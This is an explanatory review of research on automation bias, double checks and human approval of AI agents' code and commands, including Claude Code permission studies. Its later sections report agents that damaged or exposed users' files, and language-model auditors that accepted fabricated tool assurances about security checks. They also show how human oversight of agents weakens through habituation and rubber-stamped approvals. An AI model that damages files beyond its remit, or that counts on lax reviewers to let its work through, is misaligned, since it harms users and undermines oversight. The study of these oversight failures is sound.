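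Two later experiments recorded people's own judgement separately from the advice. In 2025, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, both with and without AI advice. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI advice, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment. This improved 29 of the estimates, but in the other 38, about 7% of all estimates made with AI, an expert gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these mistaken changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

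The other experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024, used a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. They first saw the stranger's past choices and judged how likely that person was to cooperate. Among players who thought this very unlikely, 6% of a control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. This is good evidence that a label can lead people to act against their own reading of the facts, although a wrong guess in a game does far less harm than a wrong dose.

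Even these experiments do not fully isolate deference, because they recorded what people thought before the advice but not what they thought when they made the final decision. The data do not distinguish a pathologist who reads the AI's estimate, looks at the sample again and comes to agree from one who still thinks the estimate is wrong but accepts it anyway. The experiments do show that these people had already formed a contrary judgement, which the pilot and student experiments could not show.

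US Army Patriot missile crews apparently had grounds to doubt their system when they fired on a British and an American aircraft in the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the crews had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although some of its displays were wrong and the crews had noticed that it was unreliable. But knowing that a system makes mistakes is weaker evidence than knowing that a particular aircraft is friendly, so the crews' doubt may have been too general to help them decide when to hold fire.

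People may also follow a computer they do not trust, to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that software for predicting future offending was particularly reliable, but still preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. This resembles Dekker's double bind, in which a procedure offers an operator some defence if things go wrong. Calling it automation bias would be a mistake, and teaching these judges that the software is unreliable would achieve little, since they already doubt its reliability.

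### Wrong answers from AI models

The aids in the early experiments gave short instructions. A language model can also give reasons for its answer, and a convincing argument for a wrong answer may be harder to reject than an instruction alone.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, and its verdicts on these were right about 60% of the time. They compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, with warnings that it could be misleading.

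Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a wider range of work, with 1,886 questions that included science problems, long reading passages and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving somebody. To help 46 people with the questions that were hardest for the AI, they showed them the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. The main comparison with unaided people used 122 questions, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 wrongly.

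| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right, without and with help | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations only (Jain and colleagues) | 71.3% and 79.3% | 61.5% and 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | 71.3% and 86% | 61.5% and about 45% |
| Two likeliest answers, with explanations (Xu and colleagues) | 43.5% and 60.9% | 19.3% and 24.6% |

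The 45% is calculated from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. The small rises in the last column, to 64.0% and 24.6%, are not statistically significant.

People who saw the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdict gained about 15 percentage points in accuracy when it was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall they were not significantly more accurate than people working alone. People who saw only the evidence gained less when the AI was right but did not lose accuracy when it was wrong.

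Xu and colleagues interpret their results as over-reliance, because help raised accuracy only when the AI was right. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were not very good at telling the two apart. But wrong suggestions did not reduce their accuracy. Unaided people got fewer than one in five of those questions right, so a wrong suggestion usually replaced one wrong answer with another. In the fact-checking study, unaided people were right on more than 60% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, so there were many more correct answers that bad advice could change. An operator who can see the equipment or the patient is more like the fact-checkers, at least on questions about what is happening in front of them.

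The later rounds of the fact-checking study are consistent with this. With more practice, people working alone judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, compared with only 70.0% for a group that saw everything the fact-checker produced, including its stated confidence. The advice had made little difference to beginners' accuracy, but it was now harmful because people had improved at the task and the AI had not.

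Saving effort does not fully explain why people accepted the AI's wrong verdicts. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. These participants seemed to take longer over each sentence, but wrong verdicts misled them as much as the others. If they had been accepting verdicts mainly to finish sooner, the extra time should have helped. Some were probably persuaded by the AI's reasoning and no longer doubted the verdict.

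Neither study asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's output, so neither can show how many had doubts. Xu and colleagues' comments on individual questions suggest that whether people had doubts varied with the task. On tedious problems, people seemed to accept a wrong suggestion instead of doing the careful work that would have led them to the right answer. On long reading passages, some seemed to have already made up their minds and rejected a correct suggestion.

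### Is it really a bias?

Following an aid that is usually right can be a sensible policy. A student in the flight experiment who obeyed every instruction and did nothing else would have scored 88 out of 100. The students with the aid averaged 88.67, and those without it 83.68. If students could only obey the aid or ignore it, obeying would have been better. This is the track-record argument for letting an authority's judgement replace your own, applied to a machine.

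The students could have done better, however, by waiting for the aid's prompt and glancing at the gauge before pressing the button. If they had also handled the aid's 12 failures as well as the students without an aid did, they would have scored about 95. The gauges were on the same screen and always accurate, and skipping them did not improve the students' performance at anything else, so "bias" seems a fair word for this.

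Accepting automated advice is more reasonable when a person has no perfect instrument to consult. Across all 1,918 sentences in the fact-checking study, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1% of the time. Someone who knew only those two figures would do better to accept every verdict than to rely on their own judgment. The advice was unreliable only on the sentences where the AI had low confidence. But some of the groups that saw a low confidence score next to the verdict still gave the verdict too much weight, so lack of information only partly explains the problem.

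Jovchevski and colleagues think that an expert who defers to a system with a good record can be biased even when the expert is unsure. They answer the objection that such deference is rational with an example of what they consider bias. A loan officer thinks, but is not confident, that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. A scoring system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with such incomes, but accepts the rating because the system is generally accurate.

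The example is convincing because the officer knows a specific reason why the system may fail in this case, just as the engineer knows that a database moved after the committee approved the restart. A pathologist who has no such reason to doubt an AI system is less clearly biased in deferring to it. Suppose the pathologist knows that the system's estimates are usually more accurate than their own and switches to its figure, but their first estimate turns out to have been right. Jovchevski and colleagues judge whether trust is excessive by comparing it with the system's actual abilities and by looking at results, and this switch would count among the 38 harmful ones. Yet it may have been the better choice given the information available.

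People also reject advice they should take. Research on *algorithm aversion*, notably by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, found that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often avoid it afterwards, even when it does better than a human. Among the questions that Xu and colleagues examined closely, there were 15 where wrong suggestions led people away from an answer that unaided people got right, and 20 where people failed to take up a correct suggestion. The Septra overdose involved both mistakes, since the resident dismissed a correct alert and the nurse relied on a bar-code match. A campaign to make staff more sceptical of computers might have helped the nurse but would have given the resident another reason to ignore the alert.

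### Measuring appropriate reliance

The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it, or trust it highly and still catch its errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance.

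The older method counts how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject correct advice (under-reliance). This can count coincidental agreement as trust. If a doctor and a computer independently make the same wrong diagnosis, the doctor's answer counts as over-reliance even though the computer did not influence it.

In a newer method, from Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, people answer before and after they see the AI's advice. The method counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and one of the two was right. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with correct advice in which the person switches to the AI's answer. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a correct first answer in which the person keeps it. Someone who always ended up with the right answer in these cases would score 100% on both.

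In an invented example, a nurse and an AI system each judge the same 100 doses. Both are right about 65 and wrong about 5. Only the AI is right about 20, and only the nurse is right about 10. When they agree, the nurse keeps her answer.

| How the nurse handles disagreements | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 0% | 100% | 75 |
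| Always accepts the AI's answer | 100% | 0% | 85 |
| Makes the right choice 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 86 |

A manager who counted only correct answers would see almost no difference between a nurse who always defers to the AI and one who can usually tell when it is wrong. The difference would become obvious if the AI got worse, or if its remaining mistakes were the dangerous ones. Final accuracy was still one of the most common measures, used in 16 of the 22 experiments.

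These measures are based on whether each decision turned out to be right, so they don't show whether it was reasonable at the time. They also count all mistakes equally, though mistakes are rarely equally serious. And 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices, who often have little of the knowledge that might lead an operator to doubt the advice.

Jain and colleagues note earlier research in which asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice reduced over-reliance by itself, presumably because people who have committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this step at least some of the time. Nurses, pilots and engineers usually see the recommendation first, so these experiments may underestimate how often people at work accept bad advice.

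## Does an earlier check make the next person less careful?

An earlier check can make the next person less careful, especially if that person sees the earlier result, has other work to do, or expects nobody to find out who missed a fault. Two checks often still catch more faults than one, but in some experiments the loss of care cancelled most or all of the benefit of the second check.

People who know about an earlier check may put less effort into their own than they would if they were checking alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. They may also look mostly at whatever the earlier checker flagged, or become so confident in the result that they explain away anything odd. A nurse checking a syringe that a colleague has prepared might glance at it without reading the label, read only the line the colleague pointed to, or notice that the volume looks large and assume the colleague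 has worked it out. The nurse is deferring only in the last case, because less effort and narrower attention keep the doubt from arising in the first two.

A partner can also make people work harder. Someone may take more care if a colleague will see the result, or may try to make up for a colleague who keeps missing things.

### What a second checker can add

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the usual calculation. If one inspector finds 70% of faulty parts, and a second is equally good and misses parts independently of the first, together they find 91%. A third such inspector would raise this to 97.3%. But if the second inspector misses exactly the same parts as the first, the pair still finds only 70%. This could happen even if both work hard, for example because some cracks are too fine for either to see.

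Engineers face the same problem with spare equipment. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The spare systems protected the aircraft against separate failures but not against one event that disabled them all.

Loafing reduces the benefit further, because each extra checker makes the others less reliable. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a calculation by Sagan in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. For example, suppose that someone working alone catches 90% of faults and that each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two people would together catch about 94%, four would catch 91%, and five only 83%.

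### Pairs watching an automated system

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues tested whether a second crew member protects against automation bias. Skitka's report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 48 students working alone and 48 pairs flew the simulated flights from the earlier student experiment, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student handled the controls, and the other helped watch for events while working through multiplication problems. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

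If both members of a pair had watched as well as a student working alone, and had missed events independently, the pairs would have missed an average of about 0.6 of the six events. With 48 crews of each kind, the researchers would probably have detected an improvement that large, though they could have overlooked a small one. They did not record where anyone looked. The second student may have loafed, been too busy multiplying, or spotted a problem and failed to tell the pilot in time.

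Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured how many of an automated system's 144 decisions people checked while running a simulated chemical plant. Each of the 36 participants could verify a decision by opening two readings. People working alone fully checked about 112 decisions. Those who thought a partner was also checking, and that only the team's result would count, checked about 85. The two members of a pair together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, but the study had too few pairs to establish that, and 125 is still more than 112.

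Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested whether people check less carefully when only the team's result is evaluated. Over two experiments, people in pairs who expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Their combined result was no better than one person's. People in pairs who expected individual feedback after the experiment checked about as carefully as people working alone, and together they found more failures. The loss therefore seems to have depended on whether anyone would find out who had checked. When several reviewers sign a form, they may have little reason to take care if nobody tells them which faults they missed.

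*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine studies from outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search, and reports that none found two people better than one at detecting errors. That is slightly too strong as a general conclusion, because Cymek's pairs with individual feedback showed an advantage.

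### Inspecting what somebody has already inspected

An operator usually acts after the reviewer has finished, unlike two people in a control room, who watch at the same time. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this sequence with 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Half the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had apparently marked the defects, and had to correct its mistakes. The researchers had scripted the marks to be perfect for the first three-quarters of the session and to leave out five defects after that.

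Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about the same area and reported similar effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, timing the inspections would not have revealed any loss of care.

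The evidence for this is thin. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would probably have missed the usual 0.05 threshold. The robot also still helped. In its worst block it marked 19 of the 24 defects and the students found another 3.3, for a total of about 22, compared with about 19 for people working alone.

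Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether it matters if the second person sees the first person's result. Participants searched for the letter E in noisy images made to resemble mammograms. In one experiment, the second inspectors saw nothing of the earlier inspection. In the other, they saw marks they believed came from a partner, though the researchers had again scripted them. The marks were correct until the last quarter of the images, which had no marks.

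| Average number found | Working alone | Second inspector | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-board defects the robot missed (of 5) | 4.2 | 3.3 | Does not apply |
| Letters, earlier result hidden (of 9) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Letters, earlier result shown (of 9, last quarter) | 3.2 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

Pairs clearly beat individuals in both experiments. When the earlier result was hidden, neither inspector showed signs of loafing. When it was visible, second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. But they did not find significantly fewer letters than people working alone, and they raised far fewer false alarms. They may have treated unmarked areas as already cleared and wanted stronger evidence before adding a mark.

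The advantage for pairs who shared results is less certain than it looks. Cymek calculated each pair's score by combining a first inspector's real findings with those of a second inspector, who had seen the scripted marks rather than the first inspector's work. This made their misses largely independent, which might not have been true if the second inspector had seen the first's real results.

Two earlier experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022) found much stronger loafing. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results cut their checking substantially, but those who did not see the results kept it up. Participants in that study had two other tasks at the same time, while those searching for letters had only one. Nurses and on-call engineers usually have several other tasks. Despite the loafing, the pairs in the 2022 study found more defects than individuals did.

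The earlier checker's record matters too. In a proofreading study that Cymek describes, people spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague had reviewed the document, but not after an unreliable one had. Spending less time is partly sensible, because a good first check leaves fewer errors to find. The risk is that a usually reliable colleague will do a poor check and the next person will still spend less time on the document.

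### Independent and primed double checks

Hospitals have long required a *double check* for some medicines, in which a second person checks work that another has already checked. In an independent double check, the second person works out the answer without knowing what the first found. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* gives the example of a pharmacist recalculating a prescribed dose of chemotherapy. In a *primed* double check, the first person passes on information that may influence the second. For example, a nurse might hold up a syringe and say, "Five millilitres, as ordered. Can you sign?" The colleague may then confirm that the syringe holds five millilitres without checking whether that is the right dose.

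Primed checks were far more common than independent ones in the largest study here. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban et al., 2021) analysed observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out an independent check for 36 of these, or 1%, and a primed check for 92.5%. The remaining 6.5% received an incomplete check or none.

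Where policy required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower for doses that received one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Primed checks may have reduced errors somewhat or not at all. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every thousand doses. The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence about whether those work.

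Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy made double-checking optional. The odds of an error were 29% lower with these checks, and the errors that did occur were potentially less serious. A nurse who chooses to ask for a second opinion may have a particular worry and mention it, which would make the check better than a routine signature. But the nurses who asked may just have been more careful in general, which is hard to rule out in an observational study.

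*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, covered 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often staff followed the policy. Few of the 13 said how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so a poor result might be due to double-checking itself or to how nurses did it.

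Direct comparisons look better for independent checks. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. ECRI reports that in one comparison, a single check caught 54% of wrong vials and a double check caught all of them. For errors in weight-based doses, the figures were only 9% and 33%. The Septra overdose was an error of this kind, so even a proper second check might well have missed it.

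Nurses have practical reasons for resorting to primed checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to following the policy. It also notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation. An independent calculation would make that hesitation easier to avoid.

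Some nurses also think the repetition is pointless. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called primed checking "performative at best". One nurse who had given the same dose for three shifts said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The dose usually is still right, unless something about the patient has changed since Wednesday.

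### When an AI reviews first

An AI system's review can direct people's attention much as a colleague's marks do. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano and colleagues (2024) had 29 professional software developers review code for faults. In one condition the developers worked without help, and in another they started from a ChatGPT review whose comments they could delete, rewrite or add to. According to *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), developers who started from the AI's review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. The later paper calls this way of working counterproductive.

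The harm comes from assuming that the comments in the AI's review show where all the faults are. This differs from loafing, because a developer could work hard on every comment and still miss a fault that the review did not mention. It also differs from trusting a wrong answer, because every comment might be correct and the developer might be right to accept them all.

An AI's explanation can have a similar effect on people checking an AI's answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a source document, and some also had a language model's explanation. Those with the explanation trusted the answers more, were more willing to accept them, and were worse at detecting errors. A different aid, which offered supporting information without recommending a decision, made people accept fewer answers and tended to make them too sceptical.

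*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, calls it *algorithmic loafing* when people mindlessly follow a machine's recommendations to avoid analysing them. That description fits some participants, but lack of effort alone would not explain why developers reviewing code looked in the wrong places.

### AI models that accept a tool's assurances

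Software companies can also have one program check another's work, with no person in between. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how language models respond to notes from a program that analyses code. They used 916 pairs of functions, which are short sections of a program. Each pair contained a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. Eleven configurations of models from four companies carried out 16,572 audits.

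Some notes were true, and the researchers fabricated others. A *false assurance* stated that a flawed function contained a safety check it lacked. For example, a note might state that line 12 made sure a number was not negative, when the line only returned an error code. A *false alarm* stated that a repaired function was missing a check it had. The model could detect either kind of false note by reading the code it had been given.

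The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same parts of the code. Four of seven models tested later lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%. Liu and Gao explain that an alarm leads the model to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, while an assurance gives it no reason to look.

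Reassuring notes made little difference to two of the first four configurations, because they labeled most functions flawed regardless of the notes. Inability to read the code does not seem to explain the errors. When deepseek-chat first checked each note in a separate step and then saw which notes it had refuted, its accuracy with false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

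It is debatable whether language models can have doubts, so "deference" describes these results only loosely. The results matter to human operators because their reviewer may be a language model. If it approves code because an earlier tool reported a check that isn't there, its approval adds almost nothing to the tool's report.

### Does a "reviewed" label change what people do?

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same AI answers with and without a label saying that somebody had reviewed them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) is the nearest survey of the evidence. It covers AI advisers that people use through an organisation, such as a company's customer-service chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of how people treat false answers from such advisers, and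 none of the 18 studies they list varied a "reviewed" or "verified" label. They think an organisation's branding may affect how well people judge an AI's answers, but say that researchers have hardly studied this.

Research on warnings is only a rough guide to how people respond to reassuring labels. In one of the 18 studies, a standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. People might ignore a reassuring label just as easily, or they might welcome a reason to stop checking.

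Two other findings suggest that a label's effect depends on what comes with it. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker misled people when its verdicts were wrong, but the reasons it gave may have persuaded them more than the verdicts did. In an inspection study that Cymek describes, researchers told some people that the first inspector was a highly experienced colleague, and told others only that it was another person. The first inspector found just 66% of the flaws, and both groups could see this. The two groups then detected flaws equally well, apparently because seeing the first inspector's mistakes influenced them more than the description did. Operators who rarely learn which approved recommendations were wrong have little such experience to correct the impression a label gives.

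To test this directly, researchers would need to attach the label at random to both correct and incorrect answers. They would also need to record both whether people accepted the answer and whether they opened the sources, to distinguish deference from a failure to check.

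## How carefully do people approve the work of AI agents?

Software developers now regularly approve work that AI systems have done or are about to do. An *AI agent* is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files or running commands. Developers may answer dozens of an agent's requests for approval in a day, and their tools record many of the answers, so software development offers better evidence than most fields about how people behave when they approve work.

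### What the approver sees

An agent's work usually passes through several checks. The agent may first present a plan. While it works, it asks permission to run commands or change files, unless the developer has turned these requests off or an automatic reviewer answers them. When it finishes, it submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes to a project's code. Automated tests run on the changes, an AI reviewer often comments on them, and a person decides whether to accept them.

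| What the person approves | What the person usually sees | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | A description of the intended work | The steps the agent will actually take |
| An action | The text of a command | The files it will change, delete or expose |
| A code change | The changed lines, test results and AI comments | What the agent did along the way, and what the tests and AI reviewer did not check |

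A developer who approves an agent's command on their own computer is an operator and can check what is on that computer. Someone who approves a pull request is often another reviewer working from a distance, because the code will run somewhere else.

GitHub's own AI reviewer does more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to its *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects. About 13,000 had a recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 59% of those, people alone reviewed 10%, and both took part in the rest. People can also read a change without leaving a comment, so someone may have looked at a change even if no human review was recorded.

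AI reviewers find problems that hurried people miss. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer. A person still decides whether to approve each pull request. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped people logging in to a service, and the engineer said they would not have caught the problem themselves.

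An approver can learn less from an AI reviewer's silence than from its comments. GitHub's AI reviewer makes no comment in 29% of its reviews. The code in those cases may be sound, or it may have a fault that depends on something the reviewer could not see. Developers do not seem to treat AI review as enough by itself. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and found that developers merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. Some of the gap may exist because people choose to review changes they already want.

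### Do reviewers relax with experience?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether people scrutinise agents' code less as they review more of it. The researchers used public GitHub records for 2025 to select 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents. These people left 11,429 reviews over seven months. The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths, and combined the results.

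| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The rise of 14.5 percentage points is the difference between the two ends of the sequence. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Just over half of the reviewers came to approve more often, 28% came to approve less often, and the rest did not change. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean that reviewers had a growing backlog.

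Reviewers became more lenient with agents' code but not with human-written code. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' code and 37.8% for human-written code in the same projects. By June, it had risen to about 40% for agents' code and fallen to 29.1% for human-written code.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less after many uneventful reviews. The main alternative is that the agents improved. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and if their code got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The comparison with human-written code cannot rule this out, because better agents would produce the same pattern. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so easier work is a less likely explanation, though a change of the same length can still be simpler.

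The researchers argue that justified trust does not explain the rise in approvals, mainly because reviewers also commented less. They reason that reviewers who had come to trust the agents for good reason would approve more but inspect as closely as before. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most did tend to be those whose comments fell most, with a correlation of −0.56. But reviewers comment mostly when they object to something, so better code would get fewer comments even from a reviewer who read every line.

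The approval rate has a similar weakness, because one pull request can receive several reviews. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves does so in one review out of three. If better code needs only one round of comments, the same reviewer approves in one review out of two without being less careful.

Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date, and found that approval rose with experience. But each reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and half the reviewers left 17 reviews or fewer, so there was little data to separate the two effects. Approval may also have risen because reviewers learned which tasks to give an agent. The study shows that approval rose and written feedback shrank, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, so it cannot show that more faults got through.

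Workload may explain part of the change. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted reviewers' comments in the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. By mid-2026, people wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted code as reviewers had written on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other code. Comments per line therefore fell even where the researchers found no sign of AI, although some of that code probably had undetected help from AI.

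Over the same period, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. If the amount of code people reviewed grew at a similar rate, they wrote at least as many comments in total as before, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. That would be better explained by reviewers being overstretched than by reviewers no longer caring. One developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) expects review to become "performative" when a team produces more changes than its reviewers can think about.

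Reviewers say they are warier of AI than their approval rates might suggest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked them how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its tests. For all eight types of change in the survey, they said they would be less willing if AI had written it. The wording and order of the questions probably exaggerated the difference, and the survey did not ask what reviewers had done in past reviews.

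### Approving commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people review permission requests from Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command that the tester should have refused, though it would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

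Improvements in agents cannot explain those approvals, because the command was dangerous by design. However, the testers were working in a test environment and may have cared less about damage there than to their own files. People who had answered 50 requests may also have differed from the others in ways besides tiredness, such as clicking faster from the start. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was announcing an automatic replacement for these requests that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a refusal rate of one in six among people who had seen few requests is very low.

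The figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company later put the figure at 97%. It thinks such a high rate suggests that many people click without reading. But a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they evidently don't approve everything out of habit. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does, since they may simply prefer another approach.

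Approval requests often give even a careful reader little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports in which coding agents had damaged or exposed users' files, or could have done so. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a request that did not make its effects clear. A few reports involved both.

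A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the file contains. Reading the command carefully doesn't show whether that code will delete anything, so it is barely safer than approving the request right away. Opening the file would be a better check, but a developer who did that for every request would save little time by using an agent.

The 80 cases are not deference, because nobody considered the particular action. The two counts don't show which habit is more dangerous, because people post reports when something goes wrong and the study has no figures for how many actions went ahead safely under each arrangement. Faults in the agents' models and in the software around them also contributed to most of the reported incidents.

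Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to be more careful when approving its commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, which was not a significant difference. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which are line-by-line displays of what has changed, were more careful with four of the seven types of action. This may be because a diff shows an effect, which a command usually does not, but careful people may also be more likely to read diffs.

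Developers who knew about the risks were no more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, and skipping close review is sensible for some familiar actions.

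The survey finding closest to deference is that half of the developers agreed they sometimes approved an agent's code without fully understanding it because rewriting it would take too long. They knew they did not fully understand the code, but that is a weaker doubt than suspecting it was wrong.

### Experienced users

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approval requests in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

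Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer checking each step and instead watching for trouble. That is plausible, and could be a better use of attention than reading 100 harmless commands. But users who have turned off approval requests can only object by interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if people watched no more closely. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

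Interrupting works well when an agent has misunderstood a task, because the user can redirect it and lose only some time, but a command can delete files in a fraction of a second, before the user can stop it. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved a loss that the user could not fully reverse.

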